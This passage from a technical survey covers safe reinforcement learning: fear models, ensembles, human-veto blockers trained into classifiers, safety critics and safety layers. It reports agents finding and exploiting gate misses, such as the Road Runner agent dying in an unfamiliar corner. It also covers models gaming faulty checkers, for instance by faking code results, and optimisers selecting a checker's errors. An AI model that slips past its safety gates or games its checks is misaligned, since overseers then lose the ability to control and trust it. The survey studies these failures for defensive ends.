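The theorem limits lost reward but not the number of catastrophes, and its bound is tightest at λ = 0, when there is no penalty. The same inequalities imply that π̃ spends no more time in danger than π*, if each step is weighted by its fear score. But that holds for a policy that has already reached the optimum, and the accidents that concerned Lipton and colleagues happen while the agent is still learning.

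No trained F is exactly zero outside the danger zone, either. For an imperfect fear model, the paper bounds the average error by 3,200 × (VC + log(1/δ))/N, where N is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. If VC is 10,000, a plausible figure for a small network, guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.01 takes about 3.2 billion examples. An appendix adds an error term for the change in the states that the agent visits between updates of the fear model. This change is another case of distribution shift, and the penalty contributes to it by changing where the agent goes.

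### Results with intrinsic fear

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs, while the plain DQN never stopped.

In Cart-Pole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. A plain DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a short fear radius, some agents ran for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, but others failed. In the failed runs, the fear model gave scores above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before each fall, when it was too late to save the pole. In the successful runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that this gradation gave the DQN more to learn from. When they widened the radius to 20, the agents with intrinsic fear far outperformed the plain DQN.

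They found that a radius wider than prior knowledge would suggest often worked best. This is in tension with the theorem, because a wider radius enlarges the danger zone and the best policy then spends more of its time there.

They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. The improvement was also large in Asteroids. In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish and has to surface for air, the agent with intrinsic fear scored much higher but lost lives at a similar rate. It seemed to lose fewer lives early on, then switch to a style of play that earned more points but led to more deaths. This is a good result for a video game, but it would be a failure if losing a life were a hard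 constraint.

Lipton and colleagues expected their method to have trouble wherever a single action, from any state, can cause a catastrophe with high probability. Deleting files is like this. The office assistant does not gradually approach a wrongful deletion, and the state just before one can look the same as the state before a harmless one. A fear model that scores only states has little information to tell the two apart, so the predictor has to take the proposed action into account.

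### Collisions predicted from planned actions

Kahn and colleagues used their collision predictor's output as a penalty in planning. At each step, the planner scored a fixed set of control sequences, which for the quadrotor were 190 straight flights at various angles and speeds. It carried out the first action of the sequence with the best score, then planned again from the new observation.

The main worry was distribution shift. A drone trained in corridors with solid walls might predict a near-zero probability of colliding with a glass door. Kahn and colleagues note that a network trained to output its own variance has the same weakness, because that variance reflects noise in the training data and is a poor measure of how much the network has failed to learn.

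They therefore trained an **ensemble**, several networks for the same task, and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. In bootstrapping, each network gets its own data set, which is the same size as the original and drawn from it at random with replacement. Such a sample leaves out about 37% of the original examples. The networks should still agree where data are plentiful, but their outputs should spread out where data are scarce, because each network depends on the few examples it happened to get.

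A robot has time to run only a few networks, which give a rough estimate of how much their predictions vary. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation and 5 on the real robots. They added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units each time a network runs, so repeated runs of one network give different answers. Dropout takes little compute but tends to underestimate the uncertainty.

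Each run produces a raw score y. An ordinary predictor would apply the logistic function, L, to the average score and report L(mean of y). The risk-averse version reports

L(mean of y + λ_STD × standard deviation of y),

where λ_STD sets the degree of caution. At λ_STD = 0 the disagreement has no effect.

Suppose five networks output −12, −10, −8, −6 and −4 for a flight past the glass door. The mean is −8, so the ordinary estimate is 0.0003. The standard deviation is 2.83, so setting λ_STD to 2 raises the input to the logistic function to −2.34 and the estimate to 0.088, more than 250 times higher. In a familiar corridor, the outputs might range from −8.2 to −7.8. The mean would be the same, but the risk-averse estimate would be only 0.0004.

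For the glass door, the estimate would be lower if the mean and standard deviation were computed after the logistic function instead of from the raw outputs. The function is almost flat at both ends, so large differences between very negative outputs nearly vanish. Converted to probabilities, the five outputs range from 0.000006 to 0.018, with a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.007. The mean plus two standard deviations is then 0.018, about a fifth of the estimate from the raw outputs.

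The planner multiplies the estimate by a collision cost that grows with the square of the speed, and adds the result to the cost of falling short on the task:

cost = task cost + risk-averse estimate × λ_COLL × speed².

Suppose that the task cost is the gap between the drone's speed and a target of 1.6 metres per second, that λ_COLL is 10, and that the predicted risk is the same at every speed. If the risk is 0.088, the total cost is lowest at 0.57 metres per second. If the risk is 0.018, the total cost is lowest at 1.6 metres per second, so a planner that took the standard deviation after the logistic function would fly past the glass door without slowing down.

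The penalty uses squared speed because a robot has to hit things to learn what a collision looks like. At a quarter of the speed, the penalty for a crash is a sixteenth as large. The robot therefore moves slowly where it is uncertain, learns from harmless bumps, and then speeds up. This makes sense for robots that can survive a bump. Violating a hard constraint on deletion has no equivalent of a low-speed collision, although an assistant could practise on copies of the files.

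### Results with collision prediction

In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly forward at 0.5 metres per second past a cylinder. With λ_STD = 0, it got close to that speed by the end of training but had fast crashes earlier in training. Higher values of λ_STD led to fewer and slower crashes but also slowed learning, and at the highest values the quadrotor never reached the target speed.

The ensemble's uncertainty evidently depended on the drone's surroundings, so the added term did more than make the drone cautious everywhere. Kahn and colleagues tested this by replacing the uncertainty with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and made the flying worse. A constant of 100 made the drone much safer but also much worse at its task.

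They also raised the collision cost λ_COLL without accounting for uncertainty, and this did not reduce crashes. This may be because the formula multiplies the cost by the predicted probability of a collision. If the predictor gives a dangerous scene a probability of 0.0003, multiplying λ_COLL by ten has the same effect as raising that probability to 0.003, which is still very small.

The real quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. Each experiment started from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. Over five repetitions, the drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, when it accounted for uncertainty (λ_STD = 2), but it took longer to approach the target speed and performed worse at the end. Kahn and colleagues thought that the drone might have settled into flying too cautiously, or that the uncertainty estimates might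 have been too pessimistic.

The evidence from the model car is weaker, with only two experiments for each setting. After about fifteen minutes of driving per experiment, the trained cars avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs, with or without the uncertainty term. Any benefit from the term came during training, when cars using it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second.

### When reward outweighs the penalty

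In both systems, a large enough reward outweighs the penalty, as with the penalty on the 40-gigabyte folder. In the Atari games, entering a state with fear score F carries a penalty of 0.5 × F, so the agent gains by entering whenever it expects more reward than that. This appears to happen in Seaquest, though Lipton and colleagues say only that the interplay between the rewards needs more study.

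A larger λ makes this less likely, but the designer has to choose it before knowing what rewards the agent will find. In Adventure Seeker the reward per turn is at most 1, so a λ of 40 is safely large, but an assistant that earns a point per gigabyte has no such limit. Making λ enormous also has drawbacks. The bound on lost reward grows with λ, and any false alarm from the fear model becomes a huge penalty for a harmless state. Blocking actions instead of penalizing them avoids the problem, and Saunders and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in 2017.

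### How far ensembles help with unfamiliar scenes

Blocking an action is no safer than penalizing it if the predictor misclassifies a dangerous scene as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. Its gate uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how each action will change that state. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one particular forbidden area. When the model predicted the result of driving into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot outside it, so a gate relying on the prediction would allow the drive.

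Their remedy adds an ensemble that predicts the next internal state, and treats an action as a violation if the members' predictions disagree too much. They used recorded runs held out of training to set the limit on disagreement so that familiar actions would seldom exceed it, which limits false alarms but does not guarantee that unfamiliar actions will be caught.

The ensemble nonetheless reduced failures. In a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three, the arm failed in 41% of runs with no gate, 30% with an ordinary gate and 20% with the ensemble. The gate with the ensemble also intervened much more often, overriding 38% of actions compared with 7% for the ordinary one, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%. On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower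 fell again in 82% of the replays with the ordinary gate and in 8% with the ensemble. Because every sequence was a known failure, the replays are strong evidence that the ensemble misses fewer failures, but they don't show how often it blocks safe actions.

Disagreement works better for recognising unfamiliar inputs than for finding errors in general. In the comparison of uncertainty methods in *probly* (2026), an ensemble clearly beat a single network at telling familiar images from images unlike the training data. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated a team that can review only a tenth of a classifier's decisions. Ranking the decisions by disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking them by how close the average prediction was to one half. Adding disagreement to the average prediction gained at most 3.7 points.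 Bernardino and Aparicio also proved, for a simplified model, that the extra information disagreement gives about errors has a limit that shrinks as the ensemble grows. Kahn's estimate avoids the main weakness of disagreement alone because it uses both the mean and the spread.

Ensembles also fail when their members make the same mistake. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with the training data. It signals an unfamiliar input only if its members' outputs differ, and members that have converged on similar solutions can all be wrong while their outputs differ little. For example, five copies of a predictor, all trained on logs from one company, may well give the same wrong predictions about how another company's staff express consent.

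Even a familiar situation can be dangerous when the robot can't observe something that affects the outcome. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement can deliver the egg intact or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot can't see. The models in an ensemble trained on many eggs can agree about the odds, so disagreement between them doesn't reveal the danger. A gate that relies on the average predicted outcome can overestimate safety. Seo and Bajcsy based their gate on the worst outcome that is still plausible under the model. In tests on a real robot arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

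## Blocking actions with a classifier trained on human vetoes, 2017

Saunders and colleagues wanted to train an agent that never commits a violation, even in its first minutes of learning. An agent learns from a penalty only after it has committed a violation, so they instead had a person veto unsafe actions before they reached the environment, then trained a network to take over from the person.

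*Trial without Error* (2017) calls a violation a catastrophe and leaves its definition to the person watching, who vetoes any action that would be unacceptable under all circumstances. For example, a car learning to drive may go very slowly, but it may never hit a pedestrian. In an interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said the approach is appealing because it is often easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best one.

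### From vetoes to a blocker

At each step, the overseer sees the state of the game and the agent's proposed action, and either allows the action or replaces it with a safe one. The system stores each decision as a label and penalizes the agent for each veto. Two of the paper's authors acted as overseers for about four hours per game, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up.

They then paused the game and trained the **blocker**, a convolutional neural network (a type suited to images), to predict the vetoes. It receives the screen image and the proposed action, so unlike the fear model it can give two actions in the same state different scores. Training minimised the cross-entropy, which treats misses and false alarms alike. They applied the preference for avoiding misses afterwards, through the threshold. A developer can start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless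 actions, and raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. This procedure doesn't weigh the harm from a block against the harm from a violation, or ensure that few violations score below the chosen threshold.

Finally, the blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The agent kept learning, but the blocker's weights stayed fixed.

### Safe substitutes

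The three test games were Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. In Pong, the bottom of the screen was off limits, and the blocker replaced blocked actions with "up". In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and the blocker kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action in that game and had to choose again. The blocker never blocked the action with the lowest predicted danger, even if every action scored above the threshold, so the agent always had a move.

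Combining a substitute action with a penalty has since done well in other tests. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of overriding an agent when a model of the system can be used to verify which actions are safe. The model can be simplified if it accounts for every uncertainty that matters to safety. In simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor, replacing the unsafe action gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty for each override improved training further.

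Substituting another action for a blocked one helps only if a safe action is still available. Saunders and colleagues therefore used only **locally avoidable** catastrophes, which an agent can avert by changing course just beforehand. In Pong, a paddle at the edge of the forbidden zone can still move up, but the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the danger is obvious no move can save the point. This restriction also meant that the overseers needed no skill at the games. A wrongful deletion is also locally avoidable, because blocking the command prevents it.

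### Blocking compared with a penalty alone

Without oversight, the agents had more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they had none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe attempted by agents that had no part in its training, including one with a different learning algorithm and one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

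For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but whose actions were not blocked after the human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than the most reward an agent could collect in an episode. They could not do this in Space Invaders, because the learning algorithm reduced every reward and penalty to plus or minus one. The penalised agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. The penalised agents also scored worse than the blocked agents, so blocking did not seem to make the games harder to learn.

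Since the Pong penalty was larger than any possible gain, a rational agent would have stopped attempting catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations for why the agent continued. It might occasionally draw a bad move by chance, because it picks moves at random according to probabilities that its network assigns, or it might be forgetting, as Lipton and colleagues had described. To test these explanations, they took the blocked agent after it had mastered Pong and counted the catastrophes it attempted with random choice and learning each switched on or off.

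| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Moves drawn at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

The rate was higher when the randomness was removed while the agent was still learning. Switching off the learning reduced it in both rows. The probability the network assigned to a catastrophic move also kept changing during training, ranging from about one in a billion, which is appropriate, to 0.3. This is good evidence for forgetting, at least in Pong, the only game where they ran this test.

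A developer could freeze the agent once it behaves well, but an agent that keeps learning needs the gate for as long as it learns. Saunders and colleagues note that the blocker itself does not forget, because its weights no longer change. For the same reason, it can't learn about dangers missing from its training data.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment. It then replays part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew that agents learn to do this. The blocker would have prevented this behaviour if it had recognised every way of dying on the first level.

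An early version of the blocker seemed to work at first, with few deaths apart from some brief spikes. The agent's score fell during the spikes, which suggests that the blocker was missing some deaths but that those deaths earned the agent nothing. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way of dying that earned it points. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker presumably failed to block this because the scene looked different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

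The penalty did not help, because the blocker also determined when it applied. When the blocker missed a death, the agent received no penalty and kept all the points that followed.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting the overseers' labeling mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Since correcting old frames reduced deaths, at least part of the blocker's weakness came from bad labels rather than the novelty of the corner.

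### Why an agent finds the gate's misses

A gate's miss rate on a set of actions may not match its miss rate on the actions an agent takes, because an agent that maximises reward doesn't choose from that set at random.

Suppose the office assistant is choosing among 1,000 possible deletions, of which 100 would be violations. The gate misses 5 of the 100 and raises no false alarms, so it allows 905 deletions. If the assistant picks one of these at random, the chance of a violation is 5/905, or about 0.6%. Now suppose it picks the deletion that frees the most space, and the five missed violations are the largest folders on the drive. Its choice is then certain to be a violation, even though the gate's miss rate is still 5%.

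The result depends on how reward relates to the errors. If the missed violations earn no more reward on average than other deletions, picking the deletion with the highest reward is no more dangerous than picking one at random. But people often need a hard constraint because breaking it is rewarded. Folders whose owners won't consent to deletion may well be large, because they contain work in progress.

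The chance of a violation also depends on how many deletions the agent compares. If the violations the classifier misses have the highest rewards, an agent that picks the highest-reward option from 10 randomly chosen allowed deletions has about a 5% chance of committing a violation. With 100 deletions to compare, the chance is 44%.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured this effect on a simulated robot arm. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a checker simulated the result of each. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the checker, such as misplacing objects by about ten centimetres. They then applied a gate, which discarded every movement the checker predicted to be unsafe, and a maximiser, which chose the remaining movement that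 made the most progress. The chosen movement was in fact unsafe at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 decisions with 75. Some of the increase may have another cause, because the count for 5 candidates leaves out 268 decisions at which none of the 5 passed the gate.

More search made the robot slightly safer overall. Khattar and colleagues also used a rule that weighs predicted safety against progress, and ran it on 60 tasks with three kinds of checker error. The share of runs with a violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With a perfect checker, it fell to 4.5%. The imperfect checker still helped, but its errors prevented most of the reduction in violations that extra search could have achieved.

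Training can also select errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a checker altered to make particular mistakes. Randomly placed errors mostly just slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write code with a made-up result, and its true score fell to nearly zero. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and still did most sums correctly, but its score stopped improving too early.

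A checker's error rate before training poorly predicted the outcome. Checkers that accepted wrong answers in only one direction, either slightly too high or slightly too low, made fewer errors at first than one that accepted both, but the models trained with them did worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) similarly concludes from 58 studies of such training that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. It also cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

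These results don't transfer directly to a gate. In arithmetic training, the checker's approval is the reward, so the model is rewarded for every wrong approval. An agent gets no reward just for getting an action past a gate, so it has a reason to exploit a miss only if the violation brings some other reward. That probably helps explain why the blocker kept working in Pong, where entering the forbidden zone brought no reward. Egashira and colleagues also found that passwords that were rare at first and appeared with bad answers tended to disappear during training, so an agent will not find every weakness.

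### Retraining on the new cases

The natural response to a miss is to label it and retrain the gate. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back whenever the agent starts to behave in new ways. Retraining should use the old examples as well as the new ones. *FAITH* (2026), a method that trains a safety filter alongside the agent, stores earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe moments so that the filter is less likely to forget them as the agent's behaviour changes.

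The article *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this kind of patching may never end. If a developer bans an action that an agent chose because it served a goal, the agent's next best choice is likely to be a close variant that falls just outside the ban, such as waiting for the coyote in an unusual corner. The argument assumes that there are too many variants to list. It does not apply to noughts and crosses, where the centre square has no close substitute, and it has little force in Pong, where the forbidden zone is a simple strip of the screen. Consent is more like Road Runner, because it can be violated in many similar ways. After a developer blocks the deletion of other people's files, the assistant could overwrite them, move them to a folder that empties itself, or shorten how long the system keeps them.

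Each round of patching also starts only after someone notices a violation. That is acceptable in a video game, but a hard constraint is supposed to prevent even the first violation.

### Taking away the reward for a miss

A developer could instead try to ensure that the agent gains nothing from the gate's errors. Suppose a person audits one in ten completed deletions and penalizes the agent for each violation found. A wrongful deletion that gains 40 points then loses points on average if the penalty exceeds 400. The audit has to rely on better evidence than the gate uses, such as the owner's own answer, or it will repeat the gate's mistakes.

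Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When the faulty checker's errors had only held back the model's progress, using the perfect checker at one training step in ten repaired most of the damage. When the errors would otherwise have caused a collapse, they had to use the perfect checker at every second step to prevent it. In most cases the models still exploited the faulty checker, but also learned to solve the sums.

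Another option is to use the gate only after training. The assistant could learn on copies of files, with real consent records determining its reward, so it would get no practice in getting past the gate. This removes only part of the problem. The robot model in Khattar's experiments never trained against the faulty checker, but choosing the best of many candidates was enough to find the checker's errors. A fallback that asks the agent for another proposal after each block is a small search of the same kind.

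A theoretical result supports the opposite approach, in which the agent trains with the gate in place. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that the best policy an agent can learn behind a perfect gate, one that intervenes only when it must, gets as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. The proof treats the gate as part of the environment in which the agent learns to maximize reward. If the gate misses a high-reward violation, however, maximizing reward means committing it. The theorem therefore supports training behind a perfect gate but gives no such assurance for a learned one. *FAITH*, which trains the agent behind a learned filter, acknowledges that its formal result is not a guarantee for the same reason.

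### Limiting the search

An agent that doesn't always take the highest-reward action is less likely to take a harmful action that the classifier fails to block. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one such agent, the **quantilizer**, proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the top few per cent. Taylor proved that choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

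In the example with 905 allowed deletions, suppose the base distribution is a random choice among them, which has a 0.6% chance of a violation. If the five missed violations have the highest rewards, picking at random from the top 10% gives a chance of about 5.5%, and picking from the top 1% gives about 55%. Both match Taylor's limits. Both are better than the certain violation that would come from picking the highest-reward deletion, but 5.5% is high for a hard constraint, and after a hundred such choices a violation is almost certain. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when the situation repeats. Quantilizing makes it safer to improve on a good base distribution, but it doesn't make one that is already too risky safe.

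Khattar and colleagues tested a less strict version, in which better-scoring movements were more likely to be chosen but the top-scoring one wasn't always chosen. With 75 candidates, the best settings reduced the share of runs with a violation by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the type of error. No single setting was best in every case.

The developer can also limit where the agent searches. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) deals with problems in which a model must learn the constraint from data. Its method keeps the optimiser inside a trust region, the area covered by the data, where the learned constraint is more likely to be right. A rule like this might have kept the Road Runner agent out of its corner, as long as the system could tell that the corner was unfamiliar. It might also have kept the agent out of the second level.

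### What the labels cost

A blocker needs examples of violations, and a person may have to watch a great many harmless actions to see one. Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to judge one action, ρ is the number of actions the person watches for each attempted violation, and N is the number of violations the blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

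The ratio ρ was low because a new agent constantly enters the forbidden zone. After the agent learned to stay out, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had avoided the zone that reliably from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of round-the-clock observation. A capable assistant built on a language model also seldom attempts a violation, so a reviewer sees few examples. Suppose one deletion in a thousand lacks consent and a reviewer needs a minute to judge each deletion. Collecting 120 examples of deletions without consent would then take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

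Vetoes can make violations rare. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to its first penalties by staying to the left of the leftmost barrier, where its shots couldn't hit any barrier. The overseers estimated that they would need 70 hours to see it shoot at the other two barriers, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. Blocking an action also prevents overseers from seeing what it would have led to, so they can't tell from the labels whether the veto was necessary.

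Handing over to the blocker still saves a lot of time. The overseers labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours, and at that rate they would have needed 500 hours to watch all 5 million frames of training. (They give the figure as 125 hours, perhaps because the agent chose a move only once every four frames.)

Each factor in the formula could be reduced, though t can't fall much below a tenth of a second because people need about that long to judge an action. A network that learns from fewer examples would reduce N. An agent that seeks out violations early, while a person is there to stop them, would reduce ρ, but one that learns the task quickly may increase it by becoming careful too soon. The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger or in familiar situations, but whatever decides when to call them back must not miss a new danger. In *UniIntervene++*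 (2026), a system for training robots, a second learning agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control. A person can still take over, whereas Saunders and colleagues let the person leave.

Testing a blocker can take far more labour than training it. Catching 120 out of 120 new catastrophes would show, with 95% confidence, only that a blocker's miss rate was below about 2.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 catastrophes without a miss. A person would have to watch the careful Pong agent for more than seven years, at 0.8 seconds per frame, to see that many. The result would apply only to catastrophes like those in the test.

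## Safety critics: predicting violations that come later, 2018 to 2026

A car travelling at 30 metres per second is 60 metres from a wall. Its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 75 metres to stop and will hit the wall whatever it does next. The mistake was to accelerate a few seconds earlier. A predictor that looked one step ahead would have put the probability of a violation near zero, because accelerating caused no immediate collision. The office assistant could make the same kind of mistake by moving a file to the bin that empties after thirty days and then closing the only account that can restore it.

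Saunders and colleagues avoided such cases by restricting their blocker to catastrophes that an agent can avert just before they happen. That restriction doesn't work for walking robots. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* that a slight scuff of one foot can leave a robot unable to recover its balance several steps later. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) calls a state safe if the constraint holds now, and feasible if it will also keep holding under the agent's current policy, so the car's state is safe but not feasible.

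A **safety critic** estimates the discounted probability that an agent will violate a constraint at some later step, given how the agent will continue to act.

### The recursion

Let c = 1 if the state s is itself a violation and c = 0 if it is not, and suppose that an episode ends at its first violation. Leave discounting aside for a moment. If c = 1, the probability of a violation is 1. If c = 0, the agent takes action a, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the policy picks a next action a′. The probability of a violation is then the average of the probabilities for all the pairs (s′, a′) that might come next. Putting both cases on one line, and multiplying the future by a discount factor γ, gives

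Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

The factor (1 − c) removes the future term once a violation has happened, so each episode counts at most one violation. E averages over the environment's response and the policy's next action. The factor γ reduces the score for each step before the violation.

The critic can learn from individual recorded steps. For each one, training moves Q(s, a) towards c + (1 − c) γ Q̄(s′, a′), where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. With γ = 0.9, the crash gets a score of 1, the action one step before it moves towards 0.9, and the action before that towards 0.81. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained their critic this way because a classifier that labels one step at a time does not learn the chance of failure across all later steps.

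### What discounting does to the score

If γ = 1, Q is the probability that a violation will ever happen. If γ < 1, a violation that is certain to come after k steps gives Q = γ^k, and the same Q can correspond to different probabilities. The table gives four cases with γ = 0.9.

| What follows the action | Chance of a violation | Score Q |
|---|---|---|
| A certain violation 5 steps later | 1 | 0.59 |
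| A certain violation 30 steps later | 1 | 0.04 |
| A 5% chance of a violation at the next step, and no risk after it | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| A 0.1% chance of a violation at every one of 1,000 steps | 0.63 | 0.009 |

A gate with a threshold of 0.1 blocks only the first of these. It allows any action that is certain to lead to a violation if the violation is 22 or more steps away. If the car picks an action every tenth of a second, it hits the wall after about 28 steps even with the brakes fully on, so the score is 0.05 and the gate doesn't intervene. By the time the score passes 0.1, the crash has been unavoidable for most of a second.

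If the job has a 10% chance of ending at every step, for reasons unrelated to safety, then Q is exactly the probability that the violation happens before the job ends. Such a job lasts at least 30 steps with probability 0.04. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the complement of Q, called survival mass, which is the probability that a randomly drawn stretch of future ends before the agent fails. With γ = 0.9 the average stretch is ten steps, so Q suits jobs of about that length and understates the danger in longer ones.

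In practice, the discount γ is often lower than 0.9. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan and colleagues used values of γ from 0.5 to 0.85 and thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35. In their maze, with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, an action that is certain to lead to a collision in three steps scores 0.125, so the gate allows it. Across all their tasks, the gate would have blocked a certain violation only if it was at most two to eight steps away, depending on the task.

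The critic predicted violations only a short way ahead because raising the discount factor γ too far spread high scores over so much of the map that the critic hardly distinguished safe places from unsafe ones. *EigenSafe* (2025) describes the extreme case, a critic without discounting. Unless a system can be made almost perfectly safe, its probability of staying safe forever is typically zero from every starting point, so this critic gives every state the same score. The paper also states that learned safety critics are only surrogates and are not calibrated to the actual probability of staying safe.

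Ju and colleagues drop the discounted sum and predict whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. They get the labels by looking H steps ahead in recorded runs, which gives the score a definite time limit. In simulation, they trained a four-legged robot on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground with harder shoves. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked better overall than one of 50, which was harder to learn and made the gate too cautious on unfamiliar ground. The scores are still not true frequencies, because Ju and colleagues fix the share of unsafe examples in each training batch, as Lipton and colleagues did for the fear model, and give less weight to later failures.

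### Correcting an action: the safety layer

A gate can't test every possible steering angle separately, as it could test three buttons. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) therefore compute the nearest acceptable action directly. They look only one step ahead and leave a margin for later steps.

Their method needs a measurable quantity that must stay under a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre. Call its present value m, the limit C and the proposed action a, which may consist of several numbers. A small network takes the state and outputs a list of sensitivities g, one for each part of the action, and the predicted next value is

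m + g · a.

If this exceeds C, the **safety layer** subtracts λg from the action, where

λ = (m + g · a − C) / (g · g).

Suppose the temperature is 26 degrees and the limit is 27. To save electricity, the agent proposes cutting the fans by one unit, which would add 1 degree, and the cooling water by one unit, which would add 2. The predicted temperature is 29 degrees, 2 above the limit. Since g · g = 1² + 2² = 5, λ is 2/5 = 0.4, and the layer changes the cuts to 0.6 and 0.2 units. The new prediction is exactly 27 degrees, and no smaller change to the action would do that. The layer reduces the water cut more than the fan cut because the water has more effect on the temperature.

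The formula assumes that at most one limit is active at a time. Dalal and colleagues found this assumption reasonable for objects moving among walls, where one wall is usually nearest, and found that corners caused no problems.

They trained the sensitivities on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, then let an agent learn to steer a ball or a spaceship inside a closed region. In four simulated tasks with ten random seeds each, the agent with the safety layer never crossed a limit while learning, though this excludes the random pretraining episodes, some of which could end in a violation. It also learned faster, because crossing a limit ended the episode. Agents that only received a penalty near the walls kept crossing them at all six margins tried.

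When they collected training data by repeating a single random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the measurements more accurately, but the safety layer built on it worked less well. Low average error on recorded data was therefore a poor guide to how well the safety layer would work.

The margin makes the layer act early enough to prevent later violations, which would otherwise require a critic to predict them. For the ball, the layer began to correct actions a tenth of the region's width from the edge. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop, but at 10 metres per second it needs about 8, so a fixed margin wide enough for the fast car would prevent the slow one from parking. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that some actions have long-term effects and limit their claim to physical systems in which a correction over one or a few steps is enough.

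Methods that move a bad action to the nearest good one have another fault, which Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025) describe in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Many bad actions are corrected to the same good action, so a small change in the agent's proposal may not change the result, and training then gets no signal about how to improve. They train a second network to turn the agent's output into an acceptable action, using a measure of how badly each action breaks the constraint. On several benchmarks, their method had less than a tenth of the violations of earlier methods. When the constraint concerns the next state, they use Dalal's linear model, so an error in that model would carry over to their method.

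### Masking risky actions: SQRL

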